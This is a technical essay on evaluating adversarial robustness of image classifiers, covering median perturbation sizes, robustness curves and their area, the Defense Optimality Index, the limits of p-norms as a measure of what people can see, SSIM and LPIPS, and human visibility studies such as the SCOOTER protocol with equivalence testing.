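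The median perturbation size over all inputs exists only if the attack succeeds on more than half of them. Rony and colleagues left this median undefined for one MNIST model because an ℓ2 attack succeeded on only 3% of the digits. A median over successes would have described about 300 of the 10,000 test digits, probably among the easiest to attack.

Even a properly computed median can hide an attack's failures if they occur on fewer than half of the images. In the same experiments, an ℓ1 attack called FMN had a median perturbation size of 7.58 on ImageNet models and succeeded on 93.9% of images. ALMA, the attack that Rony and colleagues proposed, had a median of 12.10 and succeeded on all of them. FMN does better on typical images, but its results would imply that the models have unlimited robustness on the remaining 6%. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attack with no size limit should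 always reach 100%, if only by replacing the picture with one from another class, so FMN's failures are a flaw in the attack rather than evidence of robustness.

A paper should also state how it counts natural errors, the images a model misclassifies without any perturbation. If a model already misclassifies one of five images and the other four need perturbations of 2, 5, 9 and 14, the median is 5 with the error counted as zero and 7 with it excluded. Averages over successes are still useful for describing an attack's perturbations, provided the paper says that they cover only successes. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* takes its medians over successes, states this, and computes ordinary success rates over all images the model had classified correctly.

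A weak attack overstates the perturbation size needed to fool a model, even when it succeeds on every input. *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation* (2019) found a median ℓ2 size of 1.15 on a well-known MNIST defense, where an older attack had found 3.24.

The average perturbation size of a fixed-budget attack is of very little use, because the attack isn't designed to keep perturbations smaller than ε. Cinà and colleagues find a minimum size by rerunning the attack at different budgets. They double ε after each failure, or halve it after each success, until they have one budget that works and one that doesn't. They then search between the two, for ten runs in all.

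### Robustness curves

A *robustness curve* shows robust accuracy at every budget instead of one. If d(x) is the smallest successful perturbation found for input x, with d(x) = 0 for natural errors, the curve is

$$\rho(\varepsilon)=\text{share of test inputs with } d(x)>\varepsilon .$$

A curve of robust accuracy against ε starts at clean accuracy when ε = 0 and can only fall from there. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, 2019) proposed replacing measurements at a single ε with such curves.

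One budget can mislead because curves cross. Risse and colleagues attacked small CIFAR-10 networks with PGD at three ℓ∞ budgets, all within the range that papers normally use. Their results, converted here to robust accuracy, were:

| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (training on attacked images) | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
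| Margin regularization with adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Margin regularization for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ together | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training comes first at 1/255 and last at 8/255. A paper could have picked either budget and reported a true result.

Reporting a few more budgets reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Risse and colleagues prove that for any two finite lists of budgets with none in common, there are data and two classifiers such that one classifier is more robust at every budget on the first list and less robust at every budget on the second. Their example is constructed, and real curves are smoother. Still, of the 22 robustness papers they examined from three major conferences in 2019 and 2020, 12 reported a single budget and only five examined a full range.

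Curves also reveal broken evaluations. If measured robust accuracy rises with ε, the attack is at fault, because a larger budget includes everything that a smaller one allows. DeepSec reported an MNIST attack that succeeded less often at ε = 0.6 than at 0.2. Robust accuracy also cannot exceed chance at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, because an attacker can then turn any image solid grey.

The data set a tighter limit. Risse and colleagues measured how far apart the closest images of different classes are. Under ℓ∞ the distance is 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and only 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. Once ε reaches half of that distance, a point midway between the two images lies within the budget of both, and no classifier can give it both labels. For the traffic signs this happens at about 9/255. A budget of 0.3, common for MNIST, would make no sense there. (None of these distances tells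 us whether people would notice the change.)

The compute needed to produce a curve depends on the attack. With a minimum-norm attack, the evaluator can get the whole curve from one run by sorting the distances, while a fixed-budget attack needs a run for each ε or a search over ε for each input.

### The area under the curve

To rank models or attacks, researchers often reduce the curve to its area:

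$$\text{area}=\int_0^{\varepsilon_0}\rho(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon .$$

The area under the curve up to ε₀ is the mean distance, with every distance capped at ε₀. An input with distance d(x) counts as correct from ε = 0 up to ε = d(x), so it adds d(x) to the total, or ε₀ if its distance is larger. If the curve reaches zero before ε₀, the cap never applies and the area is the ordinary mean.

The cap also makes each failure count as a finite perturbation size. In the ten-picture example, with ε₀ = 12, each failure counts as 12, so the area is 6.0 for attack A and 7.6 for attack B. The smaller area correctly shows that A is the stronger attack.

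Cinà and colleagues warn that the area depends on clean accuracy, so comparing two attacks by area is fair only if both ran against the same model. This is less of a problem when comparing defenses, because errors on clean inputs also count against a defense, but the area alone does not show how much of the difference between two defenses comes from those errors.

### Rankings across budgets and norms

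*Adversarial Frontiers* is the largest test so far of how much these choices matter. It covers 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet defenses, with 1,000 images for each combination of model and norm. For each norm, Scionis and colleagues combined several minimum-norm attacks, kept the smallest perturbation any of them found for each image, and drew the curve from these. The largest version uses up to 12,000 queries (forward and backward passes) per image.

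They also ranked the defenses by robust accuracy under AutoAttack at ten budgets. Under ℓ2 on CIFAR-10, 17 of the 20 defenses moved by at least five places in the ranking across those budgets. Under ℓ∞ on ImageNet, all 10 moved by at least two places.

Some of this movement is expected, because at very small budgets the ranking mostly follows clean accuracy, and at very large ones most models are near zero. With 1,000 images, gaps of two or three points are also within sampling error. It is more useful to compare the ranking at the standard budget with the ranking by area under the whole curve, which the study's tables allow. Under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, no defense moves by more than two places. Under ℓ2, the defense labeled C8 ranks 14th of 20 at ε = 0.5, with 62.2% robust accuracy, but third by area. For these CIFAR-10 models, relying on the standard budget is much riskier under ℓ2 than under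 ℓ∞.

Changing the norm has a larger effect than changing ε. These are the ranks by area of five of the 20 CIFAR-10 defenses:

| Defense | Norm used in training | Rank under ℓ0 | Rank under ℓ1 | Rank under ℓ2 | Rank under ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | ℓ∞ | 13 | 14 | 16 | 1 |
| C8 | ℓ1 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 16 |
| C9 | ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 2 | 3 | 7 | 15 |
| C11 | ℓ2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| C16 | ℓ0 | 1 | 18 | 18 | 18 |

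A paper that tests one norm should limit its claim to that norm, because a defense's ranking can differ between norms. The best defense under ℓ∞ is in the bottom half under every other norm, and training against three norms at once still gave a weak result under ℓ∞. However, three related ImageNet models rank near the top under all four norms.

### The Defense Optimality Index

Scionis and colleagues propose a score that needs no chosen ε. For each image they take the largest distance that any defense in the pool achieves. These distances describe an imaginary defense, the *defense frontier*, that matches the best real one on every image. The *Defense Optimality Index* (DOI) of a defense f is

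$$\mathrm{DOI}(f)=\frac{\text{area under the curve of } f}{\text{area under the defense frontier}},$$

with both areas running up to the budget at which the frontier reaches zero. The index lies between 0 and 1, and the study prints it as a percentage.

Because neither curve extends past that point, both areas are mean distances. Suppose defense A has distances 2, 6 and 4 on three images, and defense B has 4, 3 and 8. The frontier takes the larger distance on each image, giving 4, 6 and 8, with a mean of 6. A's mean is 4 and B's is 5, so their scores are 4/6 (67%) and 5/6 (83%).

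Adding a defense C with distances 0, 12 and 0 changes the frontier to 4, 12 and 8 and raises its mean to 8. The scores of A and B fall to 50% and 62.5%, although neither model has changed. Their order stays the same because the frontier only supplies a common divisor, so ranking by DOI on a fixed set of images is the same as ranking by mean distance. The frontier adds a sense of scale, but that scale depends on the pool. The study addresses this by publishing a fixed pool for others to use.

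The index depends on the attacks as well as on the pool. In six of the eight combinations of norm and dataset, the defenses ranked in the same order at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries. But every attack in the ensemble uses gradients, so a defense that hides or scrambles its gradients could get a misleadingly high score. An evaluation has to show separately that the attacks were strong enough.

### The case for a fixed budget

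A fixed budget has advantages over an area score such as DOI. If a defense paper claims robustness up to an ℓ2 size of 0.5, the relevant results are those at 0.5, and an area score can obscure them. Among the CIFAR-10 defenses, the one labelled C19 keeps 70.3% robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 and C9 keeps 58.9%, yet C9 has a slightly higher DOI (60.4% against 59.5%) because it holds up better under larger perturbations. C19 is the better choice for someone who expects attacks of up to 0.5, even though DOI ranks C9 higher.

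The area under the curve gives equal weight to all parts of the ε axis, including budgets so large that the image's correct label may have changed. A few very robust images can also dominate the area, as they can any mean. Stopping the integral at a smaller ε₀ helps with both problems, but it requires choosing a budget, which the score was meant to avoid.

Fixed budgets also keep new results comparable with old ones. RobustBench, the main public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, ranks models by AutoAttack at one budget per norm. A fixed-budget test needs less computation too, since it can stop working on an image after the first success. Under ℓ∞, AutoAttack used between 183 and 6,691 queries per image, depending on the model, while the largest ensemble could use 12,000.

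AutoAttack is also not always weaker at its own budget. Scionis and colleagues held back 13 defenses while designing their ensembles. Under ℓ2, the 12,000-query version matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13, lowering robust accuracy by 1.5 points more on average. Under ℓ∞, it matched or beat AutoAttack on only five, and AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy by 0.2 points more on average.

Most papers can report both robust accuracy at the usual ε and a curve of robust accuracy against ε. The accuracy at the usual ε belongs in the main table, next to the norm, the pixel scale and the reason for choosing that budget. The curve can go beside the table, extended until accuracy reaches zero. If the paper also lists the smallest distance found for each image, with failures marked, readers can calculate the median distance, the area under the curve or the robust accuracy at any budget they choose.

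## Why a small norm does not show that a change is invisible

Researchers use norm budgets to limit the attacker, and a budget does this exactly, because anyone can calculate the size of a perturbation and check it against ε. Many papers also treat a small norm as a sign that people will not notice the change, but only experiments with people can test that claim.

Papers have rarely offered evidence that a small norm means an invisible change. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (Sen, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) surveyed 32 papers and found that 27, all widely cited, used pixel norms in their attacks. About 20% of those assumed without evidence that norms match human perception, half used norms because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no justification. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) traces the ℓ∞ norm to an argument about measuring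 devices, which cannot register changes below a certain size, and calls the norm "a reasonable but arbitrary choice". Norms are also quick to compute, which matters for attacks that compare images thousands of times (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019, *Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples*).

### Large norms that look small, and the reverse

If the left half of a 32 × 32 colour picture is black and the right half is white, moving the edge one pixel to the right turns 32 pixels from white to black, but the picture looks much the same. The move changes 96 colour values by their full range, so its ℓ∞ size is 1, the largest possible, and its ℓ2 size is √96 ≈ 9.8, about 20 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The same happens with real photographs. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) gives two examples of slightly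 shifted and rotated photographs of this size. In each, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values changed, and the ℓ2 size was at least 15.8.

A perturbation with a small norm can still be visible. Randomly raising or lowering each pixel in a 50 × 50 patch of a larger photograph by 8 steps out of 255 gives an ℓ2 size of √7500 × 8/255 ≈ 2.7, within the usual ImageNet budget of 3.0. The change is hard to see over grass, where neighbouring pixels already differ by dozens of steps, but it can show up as a grainy square over a clear sky. The norm is the same in both places because it depends only on the perturbation's values, not on the underlying picture or where the changes fall.

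### Experiments with people

Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States and asked each to label 25 small images, choosing from ten categories. Each person saw unaltered images, images altered to fool a model, or images altered to fool both a model and people. For each norm, the two sets of altered images were equally or almost equally far from the originals.

| Distance from the original | Unaltered | Altered to fool a model | Altered to fool people too |
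|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, 4–5% of pixels on average (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2 = 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ = 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The percentages measure how often people chose the correct label. In the ℓ0 test, a member of the team edited the digits by hand to mislead people. In the other two tests, a program chose perturbations that made the images look less like the originals.

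These results show that the norm alone does not determine what people see. But the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances were 12 times and about three times the usual CIFAR-10 budgets, and Sharif and colleagues accept that smaller distances might make it impossible to fool people. A person can also recognize a frog through obvious noise, so the 89% labelling accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 6 does not show that those changes were invisible.

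Sen and colleagues measured visibility more directly, using the *just-noticeable difference*, the smallest change that a person detects. Participants started from a photograph of a panda, a macaw or a cat and pressed a key to strengthen an alteration until they noticed it. Each photograph had ten kinds of alteration. After a check for inattention, the analysis covers 42 of the 68 people recruited.

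Just-noticeable changes to the same photograph differed in size under a given norm, which would not happen if people judged changes by that norm. For the cat photograph, the median ℓ∞ size was 35 steps (on the 0–255 scale) when the change covered an 8 × 12 pixel rectangle, and 12 steps when it covered a 101 × 101 square. For the panda photograph, the median ℓ1 size was about 8,900 for changes to 96 scattered pixels and about 1,070,000 for noise from the fast gradient sign method.

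One comparison rules out every p-norm at once. If an alteration changes s values by a steps each, its size is

$$\|\delta\|_p = a\,s^{1/p},$$

so two alterations with the same s and the same a have the same size whatever p is. Sen and colleagues altered 288 red values in the cat photograph, either around the eyes or scattered at random. The median person noticed the change around the eyes at 37 steps and the scattered change at 62. No choice of p can account for that difference.

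In the panda image, people noticed a change to the central square at a median of 6 steps but a change to the whole picture only at 9.5, even though the whole picture includes the square. The team suspects that the edge of the square stood out against the black-and-white animal. At least half the participants therefore noticed the change to the square well within the common ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Participants could flip back to the original, however, which a person inspecting images in practice may be unable to do.

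The ℓ3 norm, which attack papers rarely use, varied less across the just-noticeable images than any other measure in the study, but it still varied considerably.

Salamati and colleagues tested rankings instead of thresholds. For each of ten source images, twenty people each picked the five closest matches from up to 20 altered versions. On average, a person's choices differed from the group's by 0.73 images out of five, while the five closest by ℓ1 norm differed by 1.18. The ℓ1 norm was therefore a somewhat worse guide to the group's choices than a typical member was, though the comparison covers only ten source images.

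They also built an attack around such choices. A program generates random variations of an image and hides any that the model still labels as it did the original. A person picks the remaining variation that looks closest to the original, and the program generates new variations of that one. Against an MNIST network trained to resist ℓ∞ changes up to 0.05, this attack succeeded 46.7% of the time and the fast gradient sign method never succeeded. The comparison is uneven because the gradient method is a weak attack and had to stay within the 0.05 limit, while the human-guided attack had no norm limit. The result shows that the network fails on digits people can still read, but it does not refute the claim that the network resists ℓ∞ changes up to 0.05.

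### Visibility at common budgets

Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*, showed people an image for one second, a blank screen for a quarter of a second and then another image, and asked whether the two images were the same. When the images were identical, people called them different 4.1% of the time. For ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet photographs, the rate rose from 7% at a budget of 2/255 to 11% at 4/255 and 39% at 8/255.

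Two later studies also found that visibility rises over this range. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), volunteers tried to pick out the altered photograph in pairs of face images. They did no better than chance at 4/255 and were right 60.8% of the time at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, found that people almost always missed the smallest perturbations tested but detected those at 4/255 and 8/255 fairly often. Percentages from different tasks are not directly comparable, but none of these results supports calling 8/255 invisible in general.

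Visibility also depends on the attack, even when the norm budget is the same. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) showed ten people 40 images, ten from each of four attacks, all with an ℓ∞ budget of 16/255, and had them choose the 20 that looked most altered. They chose 84% of the images from one attack, 54% from another and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to choose half the images, these rates average about 50% by design. The rates can be used to rank the attacks by visibility, but they do not measure how often people would notice each one in ordinary use.

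Whether people notice a change also depends on the setting. For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), six election security experts looked at physical adversarial examples and voted on which noise levels were imperceptible. They accepted noise up to 16/255 under ℓ∞ and 2 under ℓ2. Their ℓ∞ limit is twice the budget at which people often noticed changes to photographs on a screen.

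### SSIM, step by step

The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) compares two pictures one small window at a time. For each window, it takes the mean brightness μ of each picture, the standard deviation σ of each, and the covariance σ_xy, which measures how far the two vary together. Sen and colleagues give the formula as a product of three terms:

$$\mathrm{SSIM}(x,y)=\frac{2\mu_x\mu_y+C_1}{\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1}\cdot\frac{2\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_2}{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2}\cdot\frac{\sigma_{xy}+C_3}{\sigma_x\sigma_y+C_3}.$$

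The terms compare brightness, contrast and structure, and the constants C prevent division by numbers near zero. The final score is the average over all windows, which is 1 for identical pictures.

In the earlier example, SSIM gives different scores to noise of the same norm in the grass and in the sky. Suppose pixel values have a standard deviation of 20 in the grass and 2 in the sky, and the added noise has a standard deviation of 8 and is unrelated to the picture. With the usual constants, SSIM is about 0.93 for the grass and 0.51 for the sky.

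SSIM also fails in some cases. Sharif and colleagues found that one photograph they had slightly shifted and rotated scored only 0.36 against the original. When they replaced one actor's face with another's, the result scored 0.95, higher than the 0.87 for a copy of the original with random noise. Sen and colleagues found that SSIM, too, gave different values to changes that people had found equally noticeable.

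### LPIPS, step by step

*Learned perceptual image patch similarity* (LPIPS) compares how an image classifier responds to two pictures. Laidlaw and colleagues compute it as follows:

1. Run both pictures through the same network, and record the outputs of several layers. At each position in the picture, a layer produces a list of numbers, which can reflect patterns such as edges and textures.
2. Rescale each list to length 1, so that only the relative strength of the responses counts.
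3. Subtract one picture's lists from the other's, square the differences and add them up, dividing each layer's total by its number of positions.
4. Add the layers together and take the square root.

$$d(x,x')=\sqrt{\sum_l\frac{1}{H_lW_l}\sum_{h,w}\big\|\hat g_l(x)_{hw}-\hat g_l(x')_{hw}\big\|_2^2}$$

Here ĝ_l is the rescaled output of layer l, and H_l and W_l are the layer's height and width. Suppose a layer's output at one position is (3, 4) for the original picture and (4, 3) for the altered one. Rescaling gives (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), so this position adds 0.08 to the layer's sum. If the output for the altered picture were (6, 8), the position would add nothing, because (6, 8) also rescales to (0.6, 0.8).

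Versions of LPIPS differ. *GreedyPixel* (2025), which proposes a black-box attack, gives a formula with weights learned from human judgments and no square root. If all its weights were 1, a pair of images at distance 0.5 in Laidlaw and colleagues' version would score 0.25 under this formula. The score also depends on the network used, so a paper should name both the network and the version.

### How well LPIPS matches people

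Laidlaw and colleagues collected about 14,000 same-or-different judgments on 2,800 pairs of images. They report that the visibility of the changes correlated more strongly with LPIPS (0.94) than with ℓ2 or SSIM.

Each of the 21 points in that correlation represents one of seven attacks at one of three sizes. For each point, LPIPS is averaged over the image pairs and compared with the share of pairs that people called different. Averaging removes the variation between images, so LPIPS could rank the attacks almost perfectly and still be a poor guide to which of two images from the same attack people would notice. The correlation is good evidence for using LPIPS to compare kinds of attack, but it does not justify a rule that the change to any single image is invisible below some LPIPS value.

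The study's own results show how such a rule could fail. Two of its attacks, PPGD and LPA, limit LPIPS instead of a norm. With the same limit of 0.5, people called the images different in 9% of PPGD pairs and 27% of LPA pairs, though part of the gap may be because an attack can stay below the limit. Laidlaw and colleagues describe LPA's images as imperceptible, but people called identical images different in only 4.1% of pairs.

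### Perceptual distances under attack

LPIPS and its successors rely on neural networks, which adversarial examples can fool. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested this on a dataset where people had chosen which of two pictures looked more like a reference picture. A distance based on the network DINO agreed with the human choice 90.2% of the time, but only 1.1% of the time after an attack changed the reference picture by at most 4/255. For distances based on CLIP, another widely used network, agreement fell from 82–85% to zero.

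Training the networks on attacked images helped considerably. One retrained CLIP network matched people's judgments 91.0% of the time on clean images and 79.1% under attack. The gain was much smaller on a second dataset of small patches with blur, noise and similar distortions, which look more like adversarial perturbations. The robust networks matched people's judgments on this dataset about 74% of the time without an attack but at most about 24% under ℓ∞ attack, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

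An ordinary attack on a classifier can also distort these distances without targeting them. Sen and colleagues used a classifier's last hidden layer to measure the distance between the original macaw image and versions with just-noticeable changes. The median distance was 1.8 for scattered red dots and 13.6 for a PGD perturbation, though people found the two equally noticeable. The larger distance is unsurprising because the PGD perturbation was designed to change that classifier's answer.

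When an attack minimizes LPIPS, a low LPIPS score also measures only what the attack was optimizing. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (2026) notes that quality measures can disagree on adversarial images and reports nine of them. Several measures are harder to game than one, but their agreement does not replace testing whether people can see the change.

*RAID* (2025), a benchmark for detectors of AI-generated images, reports a mean LPIPS of 0.09 at 8/255, 0.24 at 16/255 and 0.40 at 32/255, and does not call any of these changes imperceptible. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* interprets a lower LPIPS only as lower measured distortion. It also compares settings on the images where the attack succeeded under both, because an average can fall simply when the set of successful images changes.

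*Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) compares its perturbations with familiar image changes. At 8/255, the perturbations have a mean LPIPS of 0.067, compared with 0.006 for re-saving the picture as a high-quality JPEG and 0.074 for cropping two pixels and resizing. The paper does not claim that its perturbations are invisible, and it says that some are visible on close inspection. It also finds that they are milder than the crop by SSIM, but that comparison favours the perturbations because SSIM penalizes small shifts that people barely see.

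### The case for norm limits

A norm budget is still a useful limit on the attacker. If a model mislabels a panda after a change of 1/255, it has failed whether or not anyone can see the change. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that robustness should not depend on invisibility. A self-driving car should read a traffic sign correctly even if the alteration is obvious, and many systems process images with nobody watching. This is a reason to test visible changes as well as those within a small norm.

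Norms are also easy to work with, as *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (2018), an overview of the field, points out. An attack can bring an image back within an ℓ∞ budget by clipping each value, whereas Laidlaw and colleagues had to use an approximate search with repeated passes through a network to bring one back within an LPIPS limit. Proofs of robustness need an exact definition of the permitted changes, which "any image that people cannot tell from the original" does not provide.

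Even as a limit on the attacker, though, a norm budget depends on people still giving the changed input its original label. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* shows an MNIST 7 and 9 that are 3.21 apart in ℓ2 distance. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.3, a common ℓ∞ budget for MNIST, gives an ℓ2 size of 8.4 and can leave the digit readable. An ℓ2 budget large enough to include that noisy copy could therefore also include a different digit. If an attack produced one of Sharif and colleagues' hand-edited digits, a model that read it as most people do would be marked wrong. An evaluator can rule this out by showing that people still give the original label, which is much easier than showing that they see no change.

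### Tables and sound

In a table of data, the columns are not interchangeable in the way that pixels are, and it may take an expert to spot a suspicious entry. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, use the example of a loan applicant who enters false information. A bank employee is likely to check income closely and pay little attention to minor details. They therefore multiply each change r_j by a weight v_j for the importance of that column:

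$$d_v(r)=\|r\odot v\|_p^2$$

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. If income has weight 0.9 and number of pets has weight 0.1, a change of one unit in income counts for more than a change of three units in pets. Values must also remain possible, so an age cannot be negative.

Across four financial datasets, an attack on tabular data made changes 1.7 times as large as those of DeepFool, an attack designed for images, when measured by the ordinary ℓ2 norm. Its changes were smaller than DeepFool's under a norm that weighted each column according to its correlation with the outcome, as a substitute for expert judgment. Neither measurement shows whether a loan officer would notice the changes.

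Grass in a photo can hide a change that would be visible in the sky, and a loud passage of audio can likewise hide a faint noise that would be obvious in silence. A limit on amplitude alone therefore does not show that listeners will miss the noise.

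## How to test visibility on people

Researchers who test visibility on people can ask three different questions, and each supports a different claim:

| Question | What participants see | Claim that a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Does this image look altered? | One image | Someone who sees only the altered image is unlikely to suspect it |
| Which of these is the altered image? | The image and its original | People cannot see the alteration under those viewing conditions |
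| What does this image show? | One image | The correct label is unchanged, so the model's answer is an error |

The three questions can have different answers for the same image. A beach photograph with a slightly warmer tint looks natural on its own and still shows a beach, but people would notice the tint if they saw the photograph beside the original.

A small change to an image does not guarantee that people will still give it the same label. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that subtle changes designed to mislead networks also affect what people perceive, though influencing perception is a much weaker effect than changing the label people choose. Labelling tests matter most for attacks that redraw the whole image, because the result may look natural but show something different from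 the original.

### Comparing an image with its original

In *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019) ran a side-by-side test in a laboratory with controlled lighting. They altered 12 ImageNet photographs with six attacks at five strengths each, which gave 360 images. Eighteen people with screened eyesight rated each alteration from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible), knowing that the original was always on the left.

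Ratings like these need a baseline, because people report differences that are not there. In *Security of Facial Forensics Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), 775 people rated pairs of face images on a similar scale. When both images were the same clean picture, the average rating was 4.49 out of 5. An attack that scores 4.4 may therefore be almost invisible, even though the score would look like slight damage without the baseline.

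A forced choice avoids this problem. If participants must say which of two images was altered, people who see no difference will be right half the time. The strictest version is the flicker test in the standard ISO/IEC 29170-2. As *Evaluation of Objective Image Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression* (2025) describes it, participants see the original beside an image that alternates between the original and the altered version, often eight times a second, and must pick the one that does not flicker. *Subjective Image Quality Assessment with Boosted Triplet Comparisons* (2021) reports that this test was about twice as sensitive as an ordinary side-by-side choice.

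An attack that passes a flicker test can be called "imperceptible". Failing the test is much weaker evidence that people would notice the change in practice, since nobody flips between two versions of a road sign. The test also shows only whether a change is visible, as *JPEG AIC2026* (2026) notes, and a newer part of the standard adds comparisons of three images to measure how visible it is. For an attack with an adjustable perturbation budget, researchers can instead measure the just-noticeable difference, as Sen and colleagues did.

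### The SCOOTER protocol

SCOOTER is an open-source framework for testing whether altered images look altered to people who do not see the originals. Its developers built it for *unrestricted attacks*, which have no norm budget and may recolour a photograph or redraw it with an image generator. A study of one attack runs as follows:

1. **Recruitment.** Participants come from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They must be fluent in English, report no colour blindness and use a laptop or desktop computer at full brightness. The pay is £9 an hour for about 18 minutes.
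2. **Colour vision.** Participants read digits in five coloured dot patterns, one of which contains no digit. A single mistake ends the study for them.
3. **Comprehension.** After reading examples of filters, noise and recolouring, participants see six pairs of images and pick the altered one in each. They need at least five right. The developers made these alterations by hand in a photo editor, so the check doesn't train people to spot a particular attack.
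4. **Rating.** Each person sees 50 real and 50 altered images, one at a time in random order, and rates them from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real).
5. **Attention checks.** Six more images appear among the hundred. Three are heavily corrupted photographs that anyone should call modified, and three contain a written instruction to choose a certain answer. Anyone who fails two or more is out.
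6. **Analysis.** The researchers estimate the gap between the average ratings of real and altered images with a mixed-effects model, then run an equivalence test with a margin of ±0.2 points.

These checks remove many people. Of the 128 people the developers invited to the first experiment, 17 failed the colour test, 16 failed the comprehension check, 5 failed the attention checks and 16 dropped out or had technical problems, which left 74.

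The mixed-effects model is there because ratings are not independent. Fifty people who each rate 50 altered images produce 2,500 ratings, but one person may distrust everything and one image may have a glaring purple patch. In its simplest form the model for person i and image j is

$$\text{rating}_{ij}=\beta+\Delta\cdot\text{real}_j+u_i+w_j+e_{ij},$$

where real_j is 1 for a real photograph and 0 for an altered one, u_i is the person's general tendency, w_j is the image's own effect and e_ij is the remaining noise. Δ is the gap the study wants to know. Ignoring u and w would make the estimate of Δ look far more precise than it is.

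### Why "no significant difference" does not show invisibility

An ordinary significance test checks whether the data would be surprising if the gap were zero. If they would not be, the gap may be zero or the study may have been too small to detect it, so any attack will pass if there are few enough raters. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, found 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that conclusion on a non-significant result.

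An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The researchers choose a margin in advance, here 0.2 points, and assume that the true gap is at least that large. They then run two one-sided tests, one for each end of the margin:

$$t_L=\frac{\hat\Delta+0.2}{SE},\qquad t_U=\frac{\hat\Delta-0.2}{SE}.$$

Here Δ̂ is the measured gap and SE is its standard error, which estimates how much the gap would vary across repeats of the study. The study shows equivalence only if t_L is clearly above zero and t_U is clearly below it. At the usual 5% level, this means the 90% confidence interval around the gap must lie entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

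Four made-up studies show how the two kinds of test can combine:

| Measured gap | Standard error | 90% interval | Significantly different from zero? | Equivalent within ±0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | −0.05 to 0.15 | No | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.05 to 0.15 | Yes | Yes |
| 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.15 to 0.35 | No | No |
| 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.40 to 0.60 | Yes | No |

In the second study, people rate the altered images slightly lower, but by less than the margin. In the third, an ordinary test finds no significant difference, but calling the attack invisible would be careless because the true gap could easily be 0.3.

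### What SCOOTER found

The developers tested the visibility of six attacks on 346 people. SemAdv, cAdv and NCF change colours, while DiffAttack, AdvPP and ACA use diffusion models, a type of image generator.

| Attack | Attack success rate | Mean rating, real | Mean rating, altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCF | 92.2% | 1.029 | −1.687 | 2.72 |
| cAdv | 30.8% | 0.919 | −1.674 | 2.59 |
| DiffAttack | 45.2% | 1.000 | −1.386 | 2.39 |
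| SemAdv | 14.2% | 0.921 | −1.063 | 1.98 |
| ACA | 42.8% | 0.715 | −1.155 | 1.87 |
| AdvPP | 8.1% | 0.587 | −0.519 | 1.11 |

None of the six attacks produced images equivalent to real ones. AdvPP came closest, but its gap was 0.587 − (−0.519) = 1.106, more than five times the equivalence margin.

These failed equivalence tests show that people can see the difference, because the p-value for the upper end of the margin was about 1.000 for all six attacks. A one-sided p-value that close to 1 means the opposite test, for a gap larger than 0.2, would have a p-value close to zero. A failed equivalence test alone would not show this, since a small study would fail too.

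The real photographs also scored lower in the AdvPP and ACA experiments. When the altered images were harder to spot, people started to doubt the real ones too and took longer over each image. The rating of altered images alone is therefore a poor way to compare attacks. SemAdv beats ACA on that rating, although ACA has the smaller gap between the ratings of real and altered images.

NCF and AdvPP are at opposite extremes of success rate and visibility. NCF fooled the model on 92% of images, often by spreading unrealistic colours across the whole picture. AdvPP fooled it on 8%, mostly by sharpening edges and distorting backgrounds. Because NCF ranks first on success rate but last on visibility, a paper that reported only one of these measures would give an incomplete comparison.

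The comparison between AdvPP and NCF is not quite fair, because people rated only images that had fooled the model. AdvPP's ratings therefore come from 241 photographs and NCF's from a much larger set. The photographs AdvPP succeeded on may have been the ones that needed the least change. Comparing attacks only on photographs where all of them succeeded would remove this difference.

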